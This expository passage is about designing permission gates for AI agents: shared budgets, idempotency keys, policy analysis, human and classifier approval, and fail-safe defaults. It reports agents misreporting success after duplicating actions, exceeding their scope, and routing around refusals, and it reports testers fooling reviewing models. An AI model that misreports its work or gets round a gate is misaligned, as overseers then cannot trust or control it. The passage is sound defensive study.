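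### Two agents with one allowance

A permission can be recent, unrevoked and valid in every field, and still be used up. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. *Global Coherence* (2026) generalizes the problem. If two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing, either can validly spend 6, but if both do, the total is 12. More careful checking by each agent can't prevent this, because neither check includes the combined total.

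One fix is a shared ledger with atomic reservation. Before an agent buys anything, the gate checks the remaining allowance and reserves the amount needed in one indivisible step. The second agent then finds nothing left. If checking and reserving were separate steps, both agents could see the last item as available, which is another form of the TOCTOU gap.

The alternative is to divide the budget in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for connecting agents, does this whenever one agent hands work to another, by deducting the second agent's allowance from the first's. The agents don't need to reach a central ledger while they work, but one agent can't use what another has left over. The system must also reject negative allowances. An early version of Concordat accepted them, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving one to another agent.

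A spending limit written into a token doesn't replace either method. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegating work between agents, a 50-cent budget sets a ceiling for one token, but the service that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. The protocol leaves that to the software that runs the agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites a collection of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

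### Retries after a timeout

A single agent can also exceed its allowance by repeating an action. If it orders an item and the connection times out, it can't tell whether the order or only the confirmation was lost. Giving up may leave the job undone, and trying again may buy a second item.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action, using nine recent models and 25,930 runs in simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always looked up the result before trying again, and they duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, with rates from 25% to 72% depending on the model. When the network delivered a request twice, which produces no error that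 would give the agent a reason to check, the duplication rate was 74%.

Checking first fails for a reason that better models can't overcome. Suppose an order times out at 10:00. The agent looks at 10:01, finds no order and places another. The first order then arrives at 10:02. Li proves this in general. Take any strategy that relies on looking up the result and always completes the job within time T when the first request really is lost. Let λ be the delay before a completed order shows up in a lookup, and δ the time the first request takes to arrive. If

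δ > T + λ

then everything the agent sees before it tries again is the same as if the request had been lost. It therefore tries again, and both orders go through.

Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay, but few services publish it. When Li used delays between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking got the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average.

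A stable operation identifier works much better. The agent attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request and reuses it for every retry. The service carries out the request at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted such a key, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. There were no duplicates in the runs where the agent retried with its original key while a request was still on its way. All but two of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key, and the other two came from agents that made up a new key for the retry.

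The agent's own report can't replace these measures, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Li also found that the strongest models duplicated actions less often when the service had no lookup (13% of runs) than when it had an up-to-date one (28%). They usually asked a human operator when there was no lookup, but when there was one they relied on its result, which couldn't include a request still in transit.

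The shared ledger and the identifier work together as follows:

1. Before sending the order, the gate reserves the allowance and saves the reservation with a new identifier, so that a crash cannot erase it.
2. It sends the order with that identifier.
3. If the service confirms the order, the gate records the allowance as spent. If the service reports a definite failure, the gate releases it.
4. If the request times out, the gate records "outcome unknown" and keeps the allowance reserved. It then asks the service what happened, or retries with the same identifier.

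If no answer ever comes, the gate can treat the allowance as spent, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* permits. This may waste money the agent never used, but it can't cause overspending.

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revoking a permission depends on how far the action has got. Revocation stops a request that the gate hasn't yet sent. After that, only the service can cancel the request, and revoking the agent's credentials doesn't send the service a cancellation. If the request delivered information to someone, that information can't be recalled. Revocation during a timeout also blocks the retry but leaves the outcome of the original order unknown, so the gate has to check with the service whether it went through.

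### When the agent replans instead of retrying

These repairs come from conventional software, where a retry is an exact repeat. An agent may instead respond to a timeout by trying something else. Zhou and Zhang note that it can change the arguments, split a request in two or switch to a different tool, and the new attempt will then not carry the old identifier. If an order from one supplier times out and the agent orders from another, the first supplier's protection against duplicates doesn't help, because each supplier sees a new order and fills it.

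The reservation still helps here because it is tied to the task rather than to the individual call. While the first order's outcome is unknown, the allowance of one item remains reserved, and the gate refuses the order to the second supplier. This works only if both orders pass through the same ledger and the gate recognises both as purchases. If the agent can also rent the item or ask a colleague to buy it, the ledger may not count that.

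Many actions have no natural budget. If an agent sends an email, sees a timeout and sends a reworded version, it exceeds no budget and the two messages have different hashes. Li suggests that the software running the agent should assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies. This is easy when the second attempt is nearly identical to the first. When the agent has rewritten the email, the software has to judge whether both versions have the same purpose, and it can mistake a retry for a new email or a new email for a retry. A cautious gate can avoid this judgement by holding every further email in that task until the outcome of the first is known, but this also holds some unrelated emails.

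## Mistakes in the policy, and how they are found

A permission can be current, unspent and tied to one exact action, and still be one that the shop never meant to give, because the policy behind it is wrong. The main kinds of mistake are:

| Mistake | How it could look in the shop |
|---|---|
| Wildcard (a symbol, usually \*, that matches every name of a certain form) | A rule lets refund-agent perform "payments:\*", which includes changing the account that receives the shop's income |
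| Permission never withdrawn | The agent exported customer records for an audit last year and still can |
| Shadowed rule | One rule permits refunds under $500, and another lets the same agent make any refund, so the limit has no effect |
| Exception that swallows the rule | A rule forbids refunds over $500 unless the request gives a reason, and every request gives one |
| Restriction lost in translation | A supervisor approves one refund, and the system issues a token that works for any refund |

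A restriction can be lost when a policy is turned into credentials, and reading the policy will not reveal this because the policy itself is correct. In the earlier example from Zhou and Zhang, permission to send one summary to Alice became a credential for sending mail. PocketOS's token for managing web domains had a similar fault. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract", a description of what it can read, send and change, and who can receive the data. The gate would compare the contract with the approved policy before the tool runs. Someone has to keep these contracts up to date, because a new version of a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service even though its name and arguments are the same.

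### How common the mistakes are

The first numbers on policy mistakes came from firewalls, which are gates on network traffic. Companies rarely show their firewall rules to outsiders, but *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 sets of Check Point and Cisco rules from 2003 to 2005. Wool's 2004 study had covered 37 sets, all from Check Point. Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so the 2009 study checked for 36 kinds of error that break general security guidelines. Over 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some source reach any destination with any service. In 42%, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing services that internet worms were known to exploit.

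More complex rule sets had more errors. For Check Point firewalls, Wool defined complexity as

FC = (rules × network interfaces) + named objects

and fitted this formula to the firewalls of both makers, using a comparable measure for Cisco's:

number of errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

A firewall with 100 rules, 4 interfaces and 600 objects has a complexity of 1,000, so the formula predicts 14 kinds of error. At ten times the complexity, it predicts 22. Newer versions of the firewall software did no better. Wool recommends several small firewalls instead of one large one, but the formula gives only weak support for this. Two firewalls with a complexity of 500 would each have about 12 kinds of error, although each error would expose a smaller network. The sample probably overstates the problem, because the companies were buying software to audit their rules, and some were doing so because their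 rules had become unmanageable.

In *Permissions on the Loose* (July 2026), Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code, called functions, on demand. Their software traced each function's calls to AWS in the source code and compared the permissions those calls need with the permissions the developers had granted. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. Altogether, the developers had granted 538,390 permissions, and the code needed 1,896.

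Those totals are not representative of a typical application, because the 23.3% of applications that used a wildcard for actions account for about 98% of all the permissions granted, by the paper's averages. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. Far more applications, 79.8%, used a wildcard for resources. Seven applications allowed every action on every resource in the owner's account.

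Many developers also wrote a single policy for a whole application. In a task manager with five functions, each function needed one permission but had six, so the function that lists tasks could also delete them. Other permissions were leftovers. One application had 570 permissions, and 517 of them belonged to a deployment tool that the running code did not need.

The analysis misses calls that go through some third-party libraries, so it will count a few necessary permissions as excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked this by cutting the permissions of five applications and running them. Four could be deployed, and the cuts caused one failure among their 31 functions, though some functions already failed under the original policy and others could run only on an emulator. The study also understates the excess because it takes the code as given. If a function downloads the whole customer table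 to find one order, the study counts permission to read the whole table as necessary. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about agents, that an agent's plan may need every permission when another plan would have needed fewer.

Employees leave most of their permissions unused too. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and finds that the workers used 4% of them in 90 days. Many of the unused permissions belonged to people who never used the application. Workers who did use an application used 17% of their permissions. Oso sells permission software, and a permission unused for 90 days may still be needed for the annual accounts. On the other hand, the report counts a permission as fully used even if a worker with access to a thousand documents opens only one.

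Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found excessive permissions in 99% of more than 680,000 cloud users, roles and services. A failure rate that high can't be used to tell careful owners from careless ones, so the report's account of a single investigation is more informative. Attackers used valid tokens from a sales tool to get into a company's Salesforce customer records. Afterwards the company discovered nearly 100 other outside programs connected to Salesforce, many of them dormant, unmonitored or owned by former employees.

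Withdrawal may be getting worse. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 30% of AWS user accounts with an active access key had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. Google Cloud's figure rose from about 17% to 29%, while Microsoft's has fallen since 2024. An old key does not necessarily give more access than it should.

### When the default is to allow

In most of these cases, the rule was too broad. But applications built with Lovable, a service that uses AI to make web applications from plain-language descriptions, could expose data because nobody had written a rule.

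A Lovable application runs mostly in the visitor's browser, which sends requests directly to a hosted database using a public key that is not supposed to give any special access. The gate is row-level security, a database feature that determines which rows of a table each user may read or change. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes Lovable projects that went online with row rules that were insufficient by default. Anyone could use the public key to send requests to the database and read personal data or insert false records.

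Ordinary testing would not reveal this mistake. Suppose an application's order page requests only the current user's orders from the database. The owner logs in, sees the right orders and concludes that the application works. But a stranger who bypasses the page and queries the database directly can retrieve everyone's orders.

Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, dates the discovery to 20 March 2025. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025) counts more than 170 exposed applications. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 but notes that Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the application's data. That may be a fair reading of the contract, but relying on customers is a weak safety measure because people who build software by describing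 it are among the least likely to know that a database needs row-level access rules.

Experienced organisations leave defaults alone too. Microsoft's Azure creates its AI resources with long-lived keys already in place, and Datadog found that 97% of the organisations using Azure had not changed this default.

### How refusals make a policy broader

If the databases had refused every request that no row rule covered, the order page would have come up empty and the owner would have noticed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for default deny because a mistaken refusal is safe and someone soon finds it. But someone then has to fix the mistake, usually in a hurry, and may introduce a worse one.

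Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview*, give an example adapted from a real case. Alice, a volunteer, needs to read the applications submitted in 2021, but the web server lets only staff into the applications folder. The administrator could write a new rule for the 2021 subfolder. Adding Alice to the staff group is quicker and also removes the error message, but it gives her access to everything else staff can reach. She has no reason to complain, and Shen and colleagues point out that users tell administrators about refusals but rarely about excess access.

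*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) is the main evidence on how administrators repair access policies that refuse a request. In 38.1% of the cases it studied, the repair introduced a security misconfiguration. Many of these came from trial and error, with administrators changing settings until the request worked. The study attributes the trial and error partly to error messages that do not explain the refusal. In one online discussion of a refusal by the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to turn off Apache's access control completely.

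Better information seems to help a great deal. Shen and colleagues built a tool that tries out possible changes, keeps the narrowest ones, and lists what else each would allow. They gave five real problems to 20 people, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. With the tool, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%, and diagnosis took 62% less time. The study is small and was run by the tool's developers, but the effect is large and suggests that a secure repair need not be slower. Cedar gives little help when no rule permits a request, because its list of determining rules is then empty and gives no hint about which rule to change.

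Saltzer and Schroeder were right that people notice refusals, but wrong if "safe" is meant to cover the policy changes that follow. People complain when a policy is too narrow but not when it is too wide, so over the years most changes widen it. It is less clear how much of the excess access in the cloud measurements arose this way. Oso blames access that companies grant "to avoid blocking work" and never revoke, but its figures measure whether permissions are used, not why they were granted. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted more than 40,000 permissions that cloud customers could grant, and developers may also write wildcards simply to avoid picking out the few they need.

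None of this makes default allow better. Under default deny, someone at least notices the first mistake, while Lovable's customers had no warning until outsiders looked. But changing the policy after a refusal is risky, so a gate's owner should check what else each change lets through.

### Asking a solver for a bad request

Automated policy analysis covers every possible request, while testing covers only the samples chosen. Torlak (2024) describes the method in the AWS talk *Cedar*. Software translates the policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. The solver checks whether the policy allows any request that a limit stated by the owner forbids.

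Suppose the shop has these two rules:

- **Permit:** refund-agent may process any refund.
- **Forbid:** nobody may process a refund of more than $500, unless the request gives a reason.

The owner's stated limit is that no refund of $500 or more goes out without a supervisor's approval. Let a be the amount, r mean that the request gives a reason, and s mean that a supervisor has approved it. The permit rule covers every refund by the agent, so the policy allows a request whenever the forbid rule does not apply:

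¬(a > 500 ∧ ¬r)

A request breaks the limit if

a ≥ 500 ∧ ¬s

The solver looks for values of a, r and s that satisfy both. It might return a refund of $750 with a reason and no approval, which exposes the exception that swallows the rule. The shop then rewrites the forbid rule and asks again:

| Forbid rule | A request that is allowed but breaks the limit |
|---|---|
| More than $500, unless the request gives a reason | $750, with a reason, not approved |
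| More than $500, unless a supervisor has approved it | Exactly $500, not approved |
| $500 or more, unless a supervisor has approved it | None exists |

The second version is wrong only when the amount is exactly $500. A tester who tried $499, $501 and $750 would have missed the mistake, but the solver will find it, because without approval the formula reduces to a ≤ 500 and a ≥ 500. In the third version the two conditions contradict each other, which proves that the policy enforces the limit for every amount.

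The same method can compare two policies. If a colleague reacts to a refused refund by deleting the forbid rule, the shop can ask the solver for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refused. The solver might return an unapproved refund of $50,000. This would be a good routine check whenever someone changes a policy to fix a refusal. It would also expose accidents like the one Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe from December 2021, when AWS mistakenly gave a ready-made policy for its support service permission to read stored files. The comparison covers only the rules. Adding Alice to the staff group changes the list of members but not the rules, so the solver would find the two policies equivalent.

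### Proving the analysis correct

AWS uses a solver-based tool called Zelkova to check the policies that control access to its customers' resources. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Zelkova runs a billion times a day. It is designed to be sound, meaning that if it finds no bad request, there is none. It isn't complete, so it can report a bad request that could never occur.

Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for an analysis to be both sound and complete. Translating policies into formulas is still easy to get wrong, and an error there could make the tool approve a dangerous policy. Torlak therefore built SymCert, a set of components for analysing Cedar policies, and proved them correct in Lean, which Cedar's developers had used to model the decision engine. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the translation handled rules that raise errors.

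Completeness was the harder part. Cedar lets an owner arrange resources in categories, and a solver's answer may include a category that contains itself. No real system could be in that state, so an alarm based on it might be false. SymCert rules out such loops among the items that the policy's rules can reach, then removes any others from the solver's answer in a way that provably does not change the result.

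With these components in place, Torlak wrote and proved five analyses in a single working day. They check:

- whether a policy refuses everything
- whether it allows everything
- whether one policy allows everything that another does
- whether two policies are equivalent
- whether two policies have no allowed request in common

On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found rules that shadowed or duplicated one another in three of the eight, even though Cedar's developers had published these applications as examples.

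The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data fits the policy's schema. They apply to the Lean version, but AWS's service runs a Rust translation, which AWS compares with the Lean version every day on random inputs.

### An intention that nobody wrote down

The third version of the shop's policy passes the analysis but still lets the agent split a $750 refund into two of $375. The solver doesn't flag this because the stated limit applies only to single refunds. It also takes s as given, so it can't detect that supervisors approve everything without reading it, or that a token issued later drops the condition.

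Some checks, such as the search for shadowed rules, need no stated limit. They can show that a rule has no effect, but only the owner knows whether that matters. Other methods use a substitute for the owner's intention. Wool used general guidelines, and therefore warned that the firewalls might protect their owners even less well than the figures suggested. Yeboah-Duako and Datta used the application's code.

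*Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) explains that AWS's IAM Access Analyzer shows when permissions were last used and can write a narrower policy from a user's recent activity. The new policy may be too strict, since it leaves out anything the user does only once a year. It can also be too permissive, because if an agent spent the recorded period reading files it should not have read, the policy will still allow it to read them.

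## Human approval as the condition for going ahead

Some permissions are hard to write down as rules. The shop may have no good formula for when a refund above $500 is fair, so its policy leaves those refunds to a supervisor. The gate then has to check that an authorised supervisor has said yes to this particular refund. Software can check this if the approval goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the refund. The gate holds the request and stores a fixed copy of it, with every argument filled in.
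2. The gate shows the supervisor the stored copy, not the agent's description of it.
3. The supervisor answers from a login that the agent cannot use. The gate records who answered and signs an approval that contains a hash of the stored copy, along with the expiry date and the other fields described earlier.
4. Just before the refund goes out, the gate checks that this person may approve refunds of this size and that the request still has the same hash. If anything has changed, the supervisor has to look again.

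Step 3 rules out the common shortcut of having the user type "yes" into the conversation and letting the model decide what that covers. Text in a conversation can also come from a web page or a customer's email, so a "yes" there may not be the user's.

The steps prove that a supervisor approved the exact request, but not that the supervisor understood it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents misusing files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. To show such a request in full, the gate would have to display the script or, better, the files it would change. Few products do this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security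 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real use show a raw command on a single line.

### Two people looking at one screen

For very large refunds, the shop could require approval from two supervisors. This is the two-person rule, which the US standards agency NIST calls dual authorization. NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, presents the rule as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not get the chance to collude.

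The rule's strength depends on the approvers making independent mistakes. Suppose each supervisor misses a bad refund 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, three supervisors all miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000 cases. Now add a 5% chance that something misleads all of them at once. With m for each person's miss rate, n for the number of people and q for the chance of a shared cause,

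P(all miss) = q + (1 − q)mⁿ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The risk is now about 51 times as high, and a fourth supervisor would hardly reduce it.

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that kept the money in a wallet requiring at least three people to sign each transaction. According to NCC Group, a security company, the attackers left this requirement in place and inserted malicious code into the web interface that all the signers used. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. They did not check the full details on their separate signing devices, according to a report in Communications of the ACM. Because the signatures were genuine, the system executed the request.

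Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers compute the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the one on the signing device. This would make the checks more independent, as long as the signers do not all use the same second computer.

Approvers can also make the same mistake for a shared reason without any attacker. They may all read the same misleading summary from the agent, or the second may see the first one's approval and assume that somebody has already checked the request. The gate can reduce the risk of one approver relying on another by hiding each answer until everyone has responded. It can also require approval from two different accounts, but it can't detect whether one person knows both passwords.

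### Whether people check

Makers of browsers and phones faced this problem long before AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people often do not understand permission prompts and pay less attention to a warning as it is repeated. One of these studies, a 2015 brain-imaging experiment by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, found that people habituate less to warnings that change their appearance. Research on browser warnings about faulty certificates also suggested that a warning has to fit the way non-experts think about the danger.

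Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so these rates alone do not show carelessness.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Some of the decline may also reflect who was answering, since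 people who rush through prompts reach their fiftieth sooner. Even so, 13.6% is too low for the prompt to be the main protection.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a much milder figure from a browser game in which people approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were there to find them. Real users rarely see dangerous commands and have other work to do, so the game probably overstates how well they check.

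The game is more useful for showing which threats people miss. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that went outside the task, such as reading a credentials file. They approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, although the game's log showed that this innocent-looking command would send data to an outside server. They also blocked harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output.

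People who carefully review the code their agents write do not seem to bring the same care to approving the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who had not (43%).

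These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be reasonable. But 21% of respondents said they often approved an agent's request to read secrets or other sensitive files without studying it. Inspecting diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) may help. Developers who did so were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

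An owner can measure this directly instead of using surveys. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The shop could occasionally send a supervisor a fake refund request with an obvious fault, as long as the gate never pays it.

### What a prompt is worth

A prompt loses value in two ways as harmless requests multiply. People answer more prompts for each dangerous one, and they pay less attention to each. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous and c is the share of dangerous requests that the person refuses, the number of prompts people answer for each danger they catch is

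1 / (p × c)

The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment and assumes that each answer takes five seconds.

| Dangerous requests | Catch rate | Prompts per danger caught | Time per danger caught | Dangers approved for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17% | 59 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 588 | 49 minutes | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 2,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 19 |
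| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 28 hours | 19 |

Between the first row and the third, dangerous requests become ten times rarer, but catching one takes 34 times as much review work. The extra factor of 3.4 comes from reviewers becoming less attentive, which also lets a larger share of the dangerous requests through.

Asking a human to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires and finds that protection rises with the number of requests and then falls. Nobody has yet fitted the model to real reviewers, so an owner cannot use it to work out how many requests give the most protection.

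### Asking less often

A sandbox removes the need to ask about actions that stay inside it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. If all the removed prompts are harmless, a session with one dangerous request in 100 prompts now has one in 16. If the reviewer's catch rate also recovers from 5% to 17%, the reviewer catches one dangerous request in about every 94 prompts instead of every 2,000. In exchange, the owner gives up review of anything inside the boundary. Anthropic warns that a sandbox with network access can still leak any data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to the project can still damage the code.

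Another remedy is to have users approve a scope, such as a plan, instead of each call. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more closely. However, users who approve only a plan give up control of the individual steps. For example, a plan to "clean up old branches" does not specify which branches the agent may delete.

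The loosest form of scope approval is a rule that always allows a type of command. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, the same loophole as in the OpenClaw example.

Even cautious rules written in advance can protect people less than deciding on each action individually. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage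 points less of the overreach.

The rules let little through, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most decisions therefore came back to them, and they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. The group asked about every action approved only 40%. This result fits poorly with the calculation above, because the people with fewer prompts were less careful. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anybody, and Yan's design cannot show why the approval rates differed. But it does show that reducing the number of prompts does not guarantee that people read the rest.

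An owner could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) already considered consequences and reversibility when deciding on permissions, and the study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. With this approach, the owner no longer reviews reversible actions in advance, though some cause expensive harm before they are undone. The gate must also label an action correctly for every way it can be carried out. Railway's deletions, for example, were reversible when made from the dashboard but not when made through the API.

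### A classifier in place of the person

The most ambitious remedy is to have a second AI model answer the approval prompts. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and the reviewing model checks the other 720. It approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, so the person gets three questions instead of 720.

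Published error rates for these classifiers range very widely:

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from its own staff's sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
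| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Yang and colleagues, requests with unstated limits | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with limits stated | 8% to 26% | 2% to 3% |

The first four rows come from the companies that make the classifiers, but the choice of test explains much of the difference. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that were deliberately vague about their targets, such as one to cancel old jobs in a range where some belonged to coworkers. It also counted actions that auto mode never sent to its classifier. Agents made 36.8% of their changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Even with those edits excluded, the classifier missed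 70.3% of the unauthorised actions.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same requests and found that many errors occur because the relevant rule is never stated. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so no classifier could have applied it. Stronger models did not reliably do better, but adding one sentence about which owner, environment and component the request covered sharply reduced both kinds of error. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with that sentence included, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action.

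Stating the scope therefore seems more worthwhile than building a stronger classifier. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the scope from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users will leave things out. Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's checker sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage seemed small.

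An owner who relies on a classifier gives up the user's own knowledge of what the request meant. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. An attentive user would know, for example, that a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. But this knowledge helps little if the user isn't reading what they approve. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

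The owner also gives up predictability. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees, and they report that testers misled their reviewing model into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence supports combining these remedies: a sandbox for routine work, a stated scope, a classifier for most actions that cross the boundary, and a person to review the few irreversible actions, with enough detail on the screen to judge them.

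### When nobody answers

A permission gate should not treat a supervisor's silence as approval. If it approves requests when they time out, it will release a refund that nobody approved, and anyone who can choose when to ask can exploit this by asking while the supervisor is asleep. A request that nobody answers should expire as refused or pass to another authorised person. The agent can do other work while it waits.

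Auto mode follows this principle when it runs with no user present. Three denials in a row or 20 in a session normally make it stop and ask the user, but if there is no user to ask, it ends the run. The limit matters because agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. If a supervisor refuses a $750 refund, the agent might try a $750 store credit for the same order, so the gate should hold that too.

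Treating silence as refusal can block many authorised actions. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. When Yang and colleagues gave the checker a stronger model, the model gave no verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of checking. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but the number of authorised actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a countdown unless the user cancels them. This can be a sensible design, but the permission then comes from the policy, since nobody has approved the action. The record should read "no objection within 30 seconds" so that a later reviewer does not mistake it for a person's decision.

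### Emergency overrides

Sometimes waiting for approval does more harm than skipping it. Suppose a pricing error has overcharged 400 customers overnight, some of them can't pay their rent, and the shop can reach only one of the two supervisors whose approval it needs. NIST's guidance has become more cautious about skipping approval in such cases. Under an older wording, which Tenable reproduces, organisations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The newer wording replaces this exemption with advice to consider the risk that dual authorization poses in those situations.

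An override lets the one supervisor go ahead, under three conditions that make up for the missing check:

- Stronger identification. A stolen password is worth more if it can also switch off the second approval, so the supervisor should have to use something extra, such as a physical security key. The agent must have no access to it.
- A short life. The override might last one hour and cover only refunds on the 400 affected orders, so that it does not become a standing permission that everyone forgets.
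- Later review. The other supervisor should go through every refund the next morning, using a log that the first supervisor can't edit.

The review can't recover money that has gone to the wrong person, but people are less likely to misuse an override if they know a colleague will examine it. The shop should also count its overrides. If supervisors need one every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow, and they will start treating the override as the normal way to pay a refund.

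## Interlocks and fail-safe circuits in machines and plants

A software gate can deny an unanswered request only while the software is running. Engineers who protect pipelines, factories and railways build gates that block actions even when every component that could decide has stopped working. They do this by choosing what the equipment does when it receives no power and no signal.

### Making refusal the resting state

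A shutdown valve on a pipe is the standard example, described in *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a guide from the training company Risknowlogy. An electric current keeps a small control valve in position, which lets compressed air hold the main valve open against a spring. To stop the flow, the safety system cuts the current, the air escapes, and the spring closes the valve. The valve also closes if the power or the controller fails, someone cuts the cable, or the air supply leaks away. Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip, where a "trip" is a shutdown by the safety system.

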